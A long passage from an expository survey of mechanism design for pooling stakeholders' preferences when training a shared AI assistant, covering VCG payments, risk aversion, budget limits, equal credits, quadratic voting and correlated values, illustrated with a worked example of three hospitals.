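This repair is mathematically very simple, but it would be awkward to run. Money has to flow both ways, and in the example the provider pays the stakeholder half the time. Dughmi and Peres list this among the objections to their own result. The stakeholder's largest possible bill also rises from 12.5 to 37.5, which is more than the 20 it has. The provider takes on all the risk that the stakeholders shed, so it must be rich enough not to mind.

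The new payment requires the exact expected net gain, which the designer of some mechanisms can only estimate by sampling. Dughmi and Peres show that honesty remains nearly optimal if the estimate is within a small percentage of the true figure. An estimate within a fixed amount may not be enough, because a small error in money can mean a large loss of utility for someone close to ruin. Language models are a difficult case because sampling misses responses that hardly ever occur, and Sun and colleagues point out that in practice the provider calculates a model's value by averaging the rewards of sampled responses.

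A deeper objection is that the sum of everyone's average values, which the provider maximises, measures welfare only if everyone is risk-neutral. In the example, the rule sets $x$ at 0.5. Without insurance, the stakeholder would be better off at 0.4, and nobody else would lose, because the payment exactly covers the training penalty at either level. The understated report therefore gives a better outcome than the honest one. Dughmi and Peres accept the criticism, but reply that anyone who defends the sum of values as the right objective has already assumed risk neutrality. That seems a fair answer to critics of the repair, but it is less help to a provider that still has to choose an objective.

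### Does the risk average out?

The best reason to think that risk aversion is a small problem is that an assistant gives thousands of responses. *A Direct Test of Risk Aversion and Regret* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok, 2009) explains the logic for auctions. If a bid applies to many independent auctions and the bidder receives the average profit, the risk disappears as the number of auctions grows, and a risk-averse bidder should eventually bid like a risk-neutral one.

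The same thing happens quickly to the stakeholder in the example. If the value of 50 is split equally over several independent responses and the total payment stays the same, the best report rises from about 39.5 with one response to about 45.5 with two and about 49.9 with ten. If routine variation between answers were the only source of risk, the provider could ignore it.

Two other kinds of risk don't shrink this way. One is the risk of rare, severe failures. Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 questions a year, and each answer has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an injury that costs the hospital 500. The average cost is 500 a year, but in any given year the hospital has a 37 percent chance of no such injuries, a 37 percent chance of exactly one, and a 26 percent chance of two or more. Losses vary this much despite the huge number of answers because they depend on the number of failures,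 which is small.

A hospital can express some of this fear within the rules by giving a dangerous response a score of zero and every tolerable response a score near one, so that the average reward already reflects how much it dreads the danger. But it can't use scores to express that the same injury hurts it more after a large bill, or that a second injury in the same year hurts it more than the first. The mechanism adds up scores and subtracts money, so it treats each loss separately.

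Training is the other source of risk. All 100,000 answers come from one model, so if the training run fails to instil the style a hospital paid for, every answer lacks it. Sun and colleagues allow for random errors in the process, but they assume that groups maximise their expected utility, with utility still equal to value minus payment. Their limit on the gain from misreporting therefore applies to the average gain, and a hospital that fears a bad run may care about something other than the average.

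This risk is easy to handle in one special case, when a hospital's dislike of a gamble doesn't depend on how much money it has. The hospital can then value each candidate model at a single certain sum of money that accounts for the risk that the model disappoints, and a bill lowers every candidate's value by exactly the amount of the bill. VCG works with those values. But the hospital would have to value whole models in money instead of scoring responses, and few organisations with thin reserves feel the same about a gamble before and after a large payment.

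### Risk aversion and revenue

In auctions, risk aversion also breaks revenue equivalence, the result that a first-price and a second-price auction earn the same on average. Take the two bidders from before, with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but let each have utility equal to the square root of profit. If the rival bids two thirds of its value, a bid of $b$, up to two thirds, wins with probability $3b/2$ and gives an expected utility of

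$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,b\,\sqrt{v - b}$$

This is largest at $b = 2v/3$, so bidding two thirds of one's value is an equilibrium. Risk-neutral bidders would bid half. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller's average revenue rises from 1/3 to 4/9. In the second-price auction, bidding one's true value is still a dominant strategy and the seller still earns 1/3.

In a first-price auction, a higher bid works like insurance, because it reduces the profit from winning but also the chance of ending up with nothing. A risk-averse bidder will accept that trade. The bidder also knows in advance what winning will cost, whereas in a second-price auction the price depends on the rival's bid. According to Bhalgat and colleagues, the seller earns extra revenue because buyers accept a higher average price in return for a predictable one.

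A provider trying to cover its training costs might find this attractive, since it could make stakeholders pay what they bid and earn more from the risk-averse ones. But it would no longer learn their true values. In the version of the first-price auction where the auctioneer charges the winner half of the reported value, honesty is optimal on average for risk-neutral bidders. A bidder with square-root utility would want to report a third more than its true value, because that raises its bid from half to two thirds of that value. The auctioneer could restore honesty by charging two thirds of the report, but only if it knew the bidders' utility functions. Bhalgat and colleagues note that without that knowledge, a designer generally can't even check whether honesty is optimal on average.

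### What people do in first-price auctions

People bid more than the risk-neutral theory predicts. In a typical experiment, researchers privately tell each participant what a fictitious item is worth to them, then pay the winner that value minus the winning bid. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) reconstructed human bids from published results of such experiments. Bids differed from the risk-neutral prediction by an average of 24.8 percent of the typical predicted bid in first-price auctions, and by 5.6 percent in second-price auctions, where the theory predicts that people bid their true value.

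Whether risk aversion explains the gap has been in dispute for decades. Cox, Smith and Walker (1988), in *Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that it largely does. In their main model, a bidder with value $v$ facing $N - 1$ rivals bids

$$b = \frac{N-1}{N-1+\rho}\,v$$

for all but the highest values, when the lowest possible value is zero. Here $\rho$ is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and smaller for a more risk-averse one. (Two bidders with $\rho = 1/2$ give the two thirds above.) The results of 47 experiments generally supported the model as long as $\rho$ could vary from person to person. They didn't support the simpler version in which everyone has the same attitude to risk. Too many people also bid as if a fixed amount had been added to or taken from their bids, so the researchers added a pleasure in winning for its own sake and a minimum profit worth bothering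 about.

The economist Glenn Harrison objected in 1989 that the typical participant lost so little expected profit by overbidding that the bids revealed hardly anything about preferences. Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, answered that the losses were not small when added up. In one series of experiments, participants earned $22.48 on average, when risk-neutral bidding would have earned them $48.42. Multiplying the stakes by up to 20 didn't bring the bids down.

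John Kagel and Alvin Roth argued that people also bid above their value in auctions with a dominant strategy, where attitudes to risk are irrelevant, so something other than risk aversion must cause overbidding at least some of the time. They added that bids stayed high when experimenters paid in lottery tickets, a method meant to neutralise risk attitudes. Cox and colleagues attributed the second result to the lottery method. They replied to the first that they had never claimed risk aversion explained everything. They had tested the pleasure of winning directly by adding a fixed bonus or fee for the winner, and bids shifted as their model predicted in 35 of 45 cases.

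Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok removed much of the risk instead of measuring people's attitudes to it. Their 240 participants each made 100 bids against two computerised rivals. For each bid, some received the profit from a single auction and others the average profit from ten auctions. Bidding two thirds of one's value would have earned the most on average. Among participants who saw ten results after every bid, those paid for one auction bid about 72 percent of their value, and those paid the average of ten bid about 73 percent. A risk-aversion model fitted to the single-auction bids predicted that averaging would lower bids to 70 percent. A fall this small would be hard to detect with 20 people in each group, but bids were higher with averaging in three of the four comparisons.

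Information about missed chances did change the bids. People bid more when losers learned the winning bid, and less when winners learned how little they could have paid. The researchers concluded that regret drives overbidding. But Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajicek (2015), in *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, told 624 participants beforehand what they would learn after the auction, and found no systematic effect of feedback on bids. Their participants bid only once, so regret may still matter for people who have felt it repeatedly, but it doesn't look like a general explanation of overbidding.

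People may also misjudge their chances. In *Overbidding in Independant Private-Values Auctions and Misperception of Probabilities*, participants underestimated their probability of winning and overbid. Risk aversion was still needed to fully explain their behaviour, but it seemed to play a smaller part than expected.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because some ways of distorting probabilities produce exactly the same bids as risk aversion. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, separated them by changing the highest bid that a computerised opponent could make. A risk-neutral bidder would ignore the change. Risk aversion and the usual kind of probability distortion, which inflates small chances and shrinks large ones, would push bids in opposite directions. About half of the 208 participants fitted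 neither theory, even when each was allowed up to two exceptions in six pairs of bids. Risk aversion fitted 43 participants and probability distortion fitted 65, with 21 counted in both groups.

Other evidence supports risk aversion more directly. In *Risk Aversion and Overbidding in First Price Sealed Bid Auctions*, Füllbrunn, Janssen and Weitzel (2019) measured students' risk attitudes in a separate task, then put students with similar attitudes into groups of four. Measured risk aversion was significantly related to overbidding.

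Risk aversion probably accounts for part of the overbidding, more in some people than in others. These experiments give little idea of how large the effect would be for a hospital, which has more at stake than a student but can also pool risks and buy insurance. They suggest, however, that insuring stakeholders would remove only one of several reasons to misreport.

The insurance would not work if stakeholders misjudged the probabilities. Suppose the stakeholder from the example believes that the model will use its favourite style half the time whatever it reports. Under the repaired payments, honesty gives it a sure 12.5. A report of 40 gives it 18 if the style appears and 8 if not, so it expects an average of 13. With its square-root utility, it values that gamble exactly as much as the sure 12.5, so the payments no longer give it a reason to be honest. The provider could reduce this problem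 by publishing how often models trained on different reports actually produce the style, provided the stakeholders believe the figures.

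## Budget limits and unequal wealth

Unlike attitudes to risk, a shortage of cash can break the VCG guarantee even when outcomes and bills are certain. Balanced is worth 40 to North in better care, and North's bill for it is 30, but suppose North has only 20 to spend. If North reports honestly, it wins a version it can't pay for.

North can protect itself by capping every value it reports at 20. It then reports 20 for Cautious, 20 for Balanced and 0 for Permissive. A VCG bill never exceeds the difference between a participant's highest and lowest reported values, so North can't owe more than it has. Permissive then wins with 95, against 85 for Balanced. North pays nothing, and the three hospitals get a version worth 95 to them instead of 105.

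Capping is safe, but no report, including capping, is always North's best. Here are two menus that North might face, depending on what East and South report.

| | Cautious | Balanced | Permissive | Best version North can afford | Reported value of Cautious minus Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First menu | 19 | 0 | 30 | Cautious | Must be at least 19 |
| Second menu | 25 | 15 | 0 | Balanced | Must be at most 10 |

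VCG gives North the version with the highest reported value minus price. On the first menu, North's net gain is 41 from Cautious and 40 from Balanced, so it prefers Cautious. To get it, North must report that Cautious is worth at least 19 more than Balanced. On the second menu, North cannot afford Cautious and wants Balanced, which it gets only by reporting a difference of at most 10. No single report meets both conditions. The true difference is 20, so if North reports honestly, the second menu assigns it Cautious and a bill of 25 that it cannot pay.

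North therefore has to guess what the others will report, which a dominant strategy was supposed to make unnecessary. A wrong guess may lose it little. If North claims a difference of 10 and then faces the first menu, it loses only 1, though it would lose 9 if Cautious cost 11 instead of 19. The problem arises only for hospitals with little cash compared to what is at stake. With 60 or more to spend, North could pay any bill that an honest report might bring, so honesty would again be its best strategy.

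### The dictatorship theorem

The provider could ask each hospital for its budget as well as its values, and look for a mechanism that accounts for both. Ma and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this search will fail.

Their theorem depends on whether a participant's preferences are "parallel", meaning that the extra amount the participant would pay for one alternative over another stays the same however much the other one costs. Without a budget, North would pay 20 more for Cautious than for Balanced, whether Balanced is free or costs 15. With a budget of 20, North would still pay 20 more when Balanced is free, but only 5 more when Balanced costs 15, because that is all it has left.

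More formally, write $u_a(z)$ for a participant's utility from alternative $a$ at price $z$, and $p_a$ for the price at which $a$ is exactly as good as getting the least favourite alternative for free. Preferences are parallel if, whenever $a$ is at least as good as $b$ at a price of zero,

$$u_a\big(z + p_a - p_b\big) = u_b(z)$$

for every price $z$ between 0 and $p_b$.

Ordinary risk aversion passes this test when outcomes are certain, because a utility of $u(v - z)$ depends only on value minus price. But this formula treats the assistant's benefits as money that can replace the money spent. If the benefits come as better care, and each dollar paid hurts more than the last, the hospital fails the test even without a fixed spending limit. Suppose North could borrow beyond 20, on terms that made each extra dollar hurt as much as ten below that limit. It would pay 20 more for Cautious than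 for Balanced when Balanced is free, but only 6.5 more when Balanced costs 15. This example fits the theorem better than a strict cap does, because Ma and colleagues assume utility falls continuously as the price rises.

The theorem applies when there are at least three alternatives and every participant could have any quasi-linear preferences. Suppose that all the participants, or all but one, could also have at least one type of preference that isn't parallel. Then the only mechanisms that meet the following five conditions are fixed-price dictatorships:

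- The mechanism is deterministic.
- Honesty is a dominant strategy.
- Every alternative wins under some set of reports.
- An honest participant never ends up worse off than if it had got its least favourite alternative for free.
- The mechanism never pays anyone.

In a fixed-price dictatorship, one participant picks its favourite from a price list that never changes, and the others' preferences matter at most for breaking ties.

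For the three hospitals, the theorem applies if two of them might be short of money. If only North might be, the provider can still run VCG between East and South, but North then has no say. In the proof, as long as everyone's preferences are parallel, a mechanism that meets the conditions must maximise a weighted sum of what the participants would pay, plus a constant for each alternative, and this determines the menu prices. If two participants both have positive weight and one of them might not have parallel preferences, then for some reports no alternative is best on both their menus. A hospital that might run short of money therefore either decides alone or has no influence on the outcome.

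With only two alternatives, the problem disappears. One of the two is always free, so a participant need only report the most it would pay to get the other. If the choice is between Balanced and Permissive, North's limit is 20, the smaller of its budget and the 40 it would gain from Balanced. It should report 20 whatever the others do. In the example, East and South together lose 30 from Balanced, so Permissive wins. If they lost only 15, North would get Balanced and could afford the payment.

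The theorem covers only deterministic mechanisms, so a lottery can partly avoid it. The provider could draw two versions at random, as in the universally truthful mechanism described earlier, and let each hospital report how much it would pay for its favourite of the two. With North's budget at 20, Balanced would win against Cautious and Permissive would win in the other two pairs, so the average total value would be about 98. But the best version can't win if it isn't drawn, and in the RLHF game, two models drawn at random would usually both be poor.

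The provider could also avoid the budget limits with subsidies, by charging nothing and paying each hospital the total value that the other two report for the winning version. Every hospital would then want the version with the highest total value to win. In the example, this would cost the provider 210 for an assistant worth 105. Even subsidies fail if preferences vary a little more. In a second theorem, Ma and colleagues assume that each dollar a participant pays reduces their utility at one of two rates, depending on which alternative wins. If any combination of values and rates is possible, the only deterministic, truthful mechanisms that can select every alternative are fixed-price dictatorships, with or without subsidies. This holds even if the two rates are almost equal and the designer knows what they are.

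These are worst-case results. They rule out a perfect guarantee but don't measure how much anyone would gain by lying, and a mechanism can fall short of the guarantee because of situations that hardly ever occur.

### Budgets in auctions

Auctions handle budgets better, because a bidder usually cares only about what it gets itself. In a single-item auction, each bidder can only win or lose. *Auctions with Budget-Constrained Buyers* (Che and Gale, 1994) shows that bidding the smaller of one's value and one's wealth is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction. Capping values at budgets also keeps VCG truthful in a few other simple settings, such as matching each bidder with one item, according to *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013).

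When bidders can buy several units, capping no longer works, and no truthful auction can come close to maximising total value. Dobzinski and Paes Leme state a known result that with $n$ bidders, no truthful auction can guarantee more than $1/n$ of the highest possible total, even if all the budgets are equal and the seller knows them. Giving everything to a random bidder for free already achieves this share.

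In *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012) therefore aimed for Pareto optimality, which means that nobody, including the seller, could do better without someone else doing worse. They found that if everyone knows the budgets, the existing clinching auction is Pareto optimal and truthful. In this auction, the price per unit starts at zero and rises. While the price is below a bidder's value, the bidder demands as many units as it can afford with its remaining budget. As soon as the other bidders' combined demand is smaller than the remaining supply, the bidder "clinches" the difference at the current price.

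In one of their examples, three bidders compete for three units. The first has a budget of 1 and the second 1.9, and both value a unit very highly. The third has a budget of 1 and values a unit at 1. When the price passes 0.5, the first and third can afford only one unit each, so the second clinches a unit at 0.5. The price then rises to 1, and the first and second bidders buy one unit each. The second ends up with two units for 1.5, the first with one unit for 1, and the third with nothing.

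Reporting a false value doesn't help a bidder in this auction, because the report only determines when the bidder drops out, and it is best to drop out when the price reaches the bidder's true value. For two bidders and almost all budgets, Dobzinski and colleagues prove that this is the only deterministic auction that is truthful and Pareto optimal, never charges bidders more than their purchases are worth to them, and doesn't pay out money overall. If the budgets are private, no deterministic auction meets all these conditions.

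When budgets are private, a bidder can gain by lying about its own budget to make a rival use up more of theirs. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with four units and three bidders, who each value a unit at 3 and have budgets of 6, 5 and 4. If everyone is honest, the third bidder can buy only when the price reaches 3, so it gains nothing. If it claims a budget of 3 instead of 4, the second bidder pays about 2.17 for its first unit instead of 2. The second bidder then has about 2.83 left, so it stops competing at that price, and the third bidder gets a unit for about 2.83.

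This lie works only because the units are indivisible. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that when the good is infinitely divisible, nobody gains by understating a budget, so the designer only has to stop people from overstating theirs. They prevent overstatement with a lottery over payments. A bidder who reports a budget of $B$ and owes $P$ pays all of $B$ with probability $P/B$ and nothing otherwise. The average payment is still $P$, but someone who has 20 and claims 25 risks a bill of 25.

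The lottery makes honesty optimal only on average, so bidders must be risk-neutral within their budgets. They must also regard a bill they can't pay as infinitely bad, and a hospital that expects to renegotiate its debts may not. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention a simpler alternative from spectrum auctions, which is to ask bidders for proof of funds.

Budgets also break revenue equivalence. Suppose two bidders value an item at far more than they have, and their budgets are 20 and 30. Both bid everything, so a first-price auction earns 30 and a second-price auction earns 20. The first-price auction also earns more in less extreme cases, because its bidders bid below their value and so reach their limits less often. *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Che and Gale, 1998) found that with absolute spending limits, first-price auctions produce higher expected revenue and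 total surplus. The revenue ranking still holds if bidders can borrow.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that budget-limited bidders respond as theory predicts. In *Auction design and order of sale with budget-constrained bidders*, Bergmann and Konovalov had three bidders with limited funds compete for two items of different value. As predicted, the seller did better by selling the more valuable item first.

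### What carries over to a shared assistant

The clinching auction works by dividing a supply, so it doesn't help the three hospitals choose a version of the assistant they all use. It could help them divide related resources, such as computing time or hours of expert annotation.

Making budgets public wouldn't fix VCG either, because North's two menus require contradictory reports whether or not its budget is secret. A different mechanism might still work with public budgets, since the dictatorship theorem doesn't cover that case, but related auction results aren't encouraging. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (Fiat, Leonardi and colleagues, 2010) extends the clinching auction to items of different kinds, but requires public budgets, a public list of the items each bidder wants, and a single private value that applies to every item on the list. The paper also proves that no auction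 is both truthful and Pareto optimal if bidders can have arbitrary private values for different items, even with public budgets. The hospitals' values for the three versions are arbitrary in this way.

The trick of draining a rival carries over when each hospital pays for several decisions from one annual budget. Suppose North has 60 for the year, enough to cover its bill of 30 on the first decision if everyone reports honestly. East could claim that Permissive is worth 59 to it instead of 50. Balanced would still win, by 105 to 104, and East would still pay nothing, but North's bill would rise to 39, leaving it 21 for later decisions instead of 30. East can gain from this lie without being short of money itself, but it needs a good idea of what the others will report, because if Permissive won by accident, East would owe 25.

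The revenue rankings don't carry over directly, since no stakeholder wins the assistant at the others' expense, but the reason behind them still applies. A payment rule with occasional large bills hits budget limits more often than one with steady bills, which is a disadvantage of the insurance payments for risk-averse stakeholders.

How often budgets would bind depends on what kind of limit they are. Dobzinski and colleagues call the nature of budgets "somewhat of a mystery", because a firm's limit often doesn't match the cash it could raise. The limit may be a way to control risk or just an administrative rule. In their 1994 paper, Che and Gale suggest that an organisation may keep a manager on a tight budget because the manager enjoys the benefits of a purchase but doesn't bear the cost. A hospital department choosing an AI assistant could easily be in that position. Its limit of 20 might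 then be negotiable if it could show that the assistant was worth 40.

A buyer's spending limit can also depend on what the buyer gets. In *Clinching Auctions Beyond Hard Budget Constraints*, Goel, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2014) describe hard budgets as a stand-in for subtler constraints, such as a maximum average price per unit. They extend the clinching auction to many of these, but they too have to assume that the constraints are public.

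### Truthful but unequal

A mechanism can be truthful and affordable and still favour the rich. Suppose a small clinic and a large firm share an assistant that comes in two versions, A and B. The clinic gains 90 units of wellbeing from A and nothing from B. The firm gains 50 from B and nothing from A. A thousand dollars is worth 3 units to the clinic, which has little money, and 1 unit to the firm. The clinic therefore values A at 30 thousand dollars, and the firm values B at 50 thousand. Both report honestly under VCG, which selects B and charges the firm 30 thousand. This choice maximises total value in dollars, even though A would produce more wellbeing.

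Giving the firm's payment to the clinic could in principle make up for this. The clinic would receive 30 thousand dollars and gain 90 units of wellbeing, as much as it would have got from A. But the clinic's own bid sets the firm's payment, so the clinic would want to bid just under 50 to increase its rebate. A fixed grant to the clinic beforehand would avoid this problem.

The RLHF game has the same bias, though less obviously. Its proof assumes that a point of reward for one member is worth the same amount of money in every group. If each dollar matters three times as much as assumed to a group of nine people, the group's utility is nine times the average reward minus three times the payment. This utility gives the same ranking of outcomes as that of an ordinary group of three. Since honesty is a dominant strategy for a group of three, these nine people do best by reporting a group size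 of three.

Measuring welfare by ability to pay makes the problem explicit. Dobzinski and Paes Leme propose a standard called liquid welfare, which counts each participant's value only up to its budget:

$$\sum_i \min\big(v_i(x),\, B_i\big)$$

With public budgets, the clinching auction always achieves at least half the maximum liquid welfare when the good is divisible and each bidder values every unit of it equally. If North has a budget of 20 and the other hospitals have ample budgets, Permissive has a higher liquid welfare (95) than Balanced (85). Dobzinski and Paes Leme defend using liquid welfare for markets such as online advertising, but say that favouring people by ability to pay would be "morally repugnant" for hospital beds or access to doctors. An assistant that answers patients' medical questions seems closer to these medical cases than to advertising.

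### Equal credits

One way to avoid the problems money causes is to use no currency. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this on the grounds that payments are often impractical. A less drastic option is to give everyone the same number of artificial credits. Business schools give students points to bid for places on popular courses, and the American charity Feeding America lets food banks bid for truckloads of donated food with a currency called shares.

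Equal credits remove differences in wealth but create a new budget problem. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) points out that participants have no intrinsic value for the credits, so their utility isn't quasi-linear. Suppose each hospital gets 100 credits for a single decision under VCG. Unspent credits are useless, so North wants the best version it can afford. If Cautious costs 90 and Balanced is free, North wants Cautious and must report a difference of at least 90 between the two. If Cautious costs 110, Balanced 60 and Permissive nothing, North wants Balanced and must report a difference of at most 50 between Cautious and Balanced. This is the same contradiction as before, except that even the richest hospital now faces it.

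Credits also carry less information than money. Cai, Li and Wu (2026) explain in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* that credits reveal how strongly a participant prefers one thing to another, but not how much the participant cares overall. When there is only one item, everyone who wants it has the same reason to spend all their credits, so credits can't separate high values from low ones.

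Cai and colleagues compare credits with auctions in which bidders bid with wasted effort, such as queueing. For many items with independent values, the better of the two always delivers at least $1/3.80$ of the greatest possible benefit to the bidders, after subtracting the waste, while either one alone in some cases delivers almost none of it. This supports using credits, but the support is limited for the hospitals because the designer gives each bidder a different budget based on the likely distribution of values, the items go to individual bidders, and the guarantee for credits holds in equilibrium rather than in dominant strategies.

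Shared goods also tempt participants to free-ride. If East and South both want Permissive, each would like the other to spend the credits. Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, study a case like this, in which participants spend credits over many rounds on goods that several of them can share, such as telescope data. The organiser can deny access to participants who don't contribute enough. Each participant scales its values up or down so that its credits last until the end. Onyeze and colleagues show that, with a suitable payment rule in each round, nobody can gain much by departing from this strategy. The outcome is also roughly one where no group could make all its members better off using only its own share of the resources. The approximation gets slowly worse as the number of participants grows. Onyeze and colleagues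 don't measure success by total value, because without money the participants' values have no common unit.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is the best-known attempt to make credits behave like money. In the version of Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, a community makes many decisions between two options, and everyone starts with a stock of credits, for example an equal one. Casting $v$ votes on a decision costs $v^2$ credits. If a win is worth $g$ credits to a voter, and each extra vote raises the chance of winning by $p$, the voter chooses $v$ to maximise

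$$p\,g\,v - v^2$$

The best choice is $v = pg/2$. If everyone has the same $p$, votes are proportional to values, and the option with the higher total value wins. Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price has this property for every set of values. As the price gets closer to linear, the voter with the strongest preference dominates, and as it gets steeper, the result approaches that of giving everyone one vote.

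The formula subtracts credits from value as if they were money. Lalley and Weyl justify this by assuming many decisions, each small enough that a saved credit always has about the same value for later votes. Three hospitals choosing a shared assistant to use for years are making one large decision. Their decision also has three options, while quadratic voting is designed for two.

Quadratic voting also doesn't make honesty a dominant strategy, since the right number of votes depends on $p$, which depends on what others do. Suppose the hospitals vote between Balanced and Permissive. North values a win for Balanced at 40, while East and South each value a win for Permissive at 15. If they agree on $p$, they buy votes in proportion to these values, and Balanced wins by 40 to 30. If North thinks that a vote is half as likely to matter as the others do, it buys half as many votes, and Balanced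 loses by 20 to 30. Such differences should matter less in a large population. *Nash Equilbria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), by Lalley and Weyl, proves that for large numbers of voters whose values average zero, equilibrium votes become nearly proportional to values.

Lalley and Weyl also cite calculations for smaller populations, in which welfare losses rarely exceeded a few percentage points, and experiments in which people's votes were roughly proportional to their values. They still advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes political or corporate decisions without more small-scale trials. It also depends on each participant having only one account. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows that splitting the same credits among $n$ accounts multiplies the votes by $\sqrt{n}$.

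Even if everyone votes as the theory says, equal credits may not help the clinic. Suppose the clinic and the firm each have 100 credits to spend across two decisions on which they disagree. Winning the first, the choice between A and B, is worth 90 units of wellbeing to the clinic and 50 to the firm. Winning the second is worth 90 to the clinic and 10 to the firm. If a vote is equally likely to matter in both decisions, each side buys votes in proportion to its stakes. The clinic casts about 7.1 votes on each decision, while the firm casts 9.8 on the first and 2.0 on the second. B wins again, this time because the clinic cares a great deal about both decisions and cannot show that it has more at stake overall.

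## Correlated preferences and shared information

Hospitals in one city treat similar patients, so if North wants a cautious assistant, South probably does too. Anyone who learned North's values could guess South's more accurately. But South doesn't need to know North's values, because it already knows what each version of the assistant is worth to it. Economists call such values private but correlated.

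Values are interdependent when one hospital's information changes what an outcome is worth to another. For example, this would happen if North had safety data that made Permissive less attractive to South.

Correlation leaves the VCG guarantee intact, though it undermines revenue equivalence. Interdependence breaks the guarantee itself.

### Betting on the others' reports

Under VCG, the other hospitals' reports determine a menu, and North gets the best item on it by reporting honestly. This is true however likely those reports are, so correlation doesn't change North's incentive to report honestly.

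Revenue equivalence does depend on likelihoods. A truthful rule stays truthful if the provider adds a charge to North's bill that depends only on what East and South report. When values are independent, North's expected charge is the same whatever its own values are. When values are correlated, North expects different reports from East and South if its own values are high than if they are low, so its expected charge can depend on its values.

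Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, identified the auctions in which a seller can use the correlation between bidders' preferences to earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay. Their method, introduced in 1985, uses lotteries that work like bets on the other bidders' reports.

Suppose two stakeholders each have a high or a low value for an assistant, and their values match with probability 0.8. Anyone who reports "high" receives $K/3$ if the other reports "high" and pays $4K/3$ if the other reports "low". The bet for someone who reports "low" is the mirror image. If the other stakeholder is honest, a true high type who reports "high" expects

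$$0.8 \cdot \tfrac{K}{3} - 0.2 \cdot \tfrac{4K}{3} = 0$$

and a true low type who reports "high" expects

$$0.2 \cdot \tfrac{K}{3} - 0.8 \cdot \tfrac{4K}{3} = -K$$

Honesty costs nothing on average and lying costs $K$, which the provider can set as high as it likes.

Suppose the assistant is worth 40 to a high type and 10 to a low type, and the provider supplies it to both whatever they report. Without the bets, the provider would have to charge everyone the same price, because a high type would otherwise claim to be low. With $K = 30$, it can charge high types 40 and low types 10, because a high type who claims to be low saves 30 on the price but loses 30 on the bet. Both types still get the assistant, but they now pay exactly what it is worth to them, so they no longer gain anything from it.

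The same trick can also help a group fund a shared good. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) describes two participants who must decide whether to fund a good that costs 0.9 and is worth 1 to a high type and nothing to a low type. If their types were independent, no voluntary scheme that covered its costs on average could provide the good every time it was worth having, because each participant would be tempted to let the other pay.

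If the two participants' types match with probability 2/3, such a scheme exists. Neeman starts with a VCG-style mechanism that covers the cost but gives a high type an average gain of 0.57 and a low type an average loss of 0.17, so a low type would refuse to take part. Neeman then adds a side bet that pays each participant 0.9 if the other reports "low" and charges 1.3 if the other reports "high", which brings the average gain of both types to zero. Honesty is still a dominant strategy because a participant's own report doesn't affect their side bet.

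### Deep pockets and known beliefs

The bets grow as the correlation weakens. If the stakeholders match with probability $q$, the payment for a mismatch is

$$\frac{q}{2q - 1}\,K$$

At $q = 0.8$ this is $4K/3$, and at $q = 0.51$ it is $25.5K$. With $K = 30$ and $q = 0.51$, a stakeholder would win 735 or lose 765 in a dispute over an assistant worth at most 40 to it.

A stakeholder with only 20 to lose can't take such a bet. The provider could penalise it for lying by at most 15 when $q$ is 0.8, but by less than 1 when $q$ is 0.51. According to Neeman's summary, *Continuity in auction design* (Robert, 1991) shows more generally that the seller's profit changes continuously with the probabilities if bidders are risk-averse or can lose only a limited amount. Bidders keep some of their gains when values are independent, so they must also keep some when values are nearly independent.

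The provider also has to know what the stakeholders believe about each other. If it designs the bets for a match probability of 0.51 and the true figure is 0.49, then on average an honest stakeholder loses $K$ and a liar loses nothing. Errors do less harm when the bets are designed for 0.8. If the true figure is 0.7, honest stakeholders still do better than liars, but they lose $K/6$ on average and may refuse to take part.

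Neeman raises a deeper problem. The bets can separate people by their beliefs but not by their values. A hospital with plenty of clinicians might have little use for an assistant but know that its neighbours are desperate for one. It would accept the same bets as a hospital that was desperate itself. When Neeman adds a type like this to the example, the temptation to free-ride returns. As the group grows, the chance that a voluntary, self-funding scheme provides the good shrinks to zero if a person's beliefs never rule out any possible value for that person and the cost grows at least in proportion to the number of people.

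Economists disagree about how often beliefs reveal values. Beliefs reveal values in almost all models with a fixed, finite number of types. But Neeman reports an argument by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris that every such model is very close to one in which beliefs don't reveal values, because each type has a tiny chance of having different values with the same beliefs. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, add that the original result depends on the family of models not being convex, meaning that a mixture of two models in the family can fall outside it.

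For a provider that only wants honest reports, all this is reassuring. It can run VCG and ignore the correlation.

### The tester and the user

Interdependent values are a more serious problem. Suppose a tester has examined a new model and knows whether it is safe, while the user who will rely on it can't tell. If the model is withheld, neither gains nor loses anything.

| | Value of release to tester | Value of release to user | Total |
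|---|---|---|---|
| Model is safe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Model is unsafe | 6 | −20 | −14 |

The provider has to work out the user's value from the tester's report. When the model is unsafe, a tester who admits it gets nothing, because VCG withholds the model. If the tester reports "safe" instead, VCG releases the model and charges the tester nothing, because the user appears to gain 10 and the tester therefore appears to cause no loss. The tester gains 6, but the user actually loses 20.

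The first step in the proof that honesty is optimal is that nobody's report affects their own menu prices. That step fails here because release costs the tester 20 if it reports "unsafe" and nothing if it reports "safe", so it can lower its own price by falsely reporting "safe".

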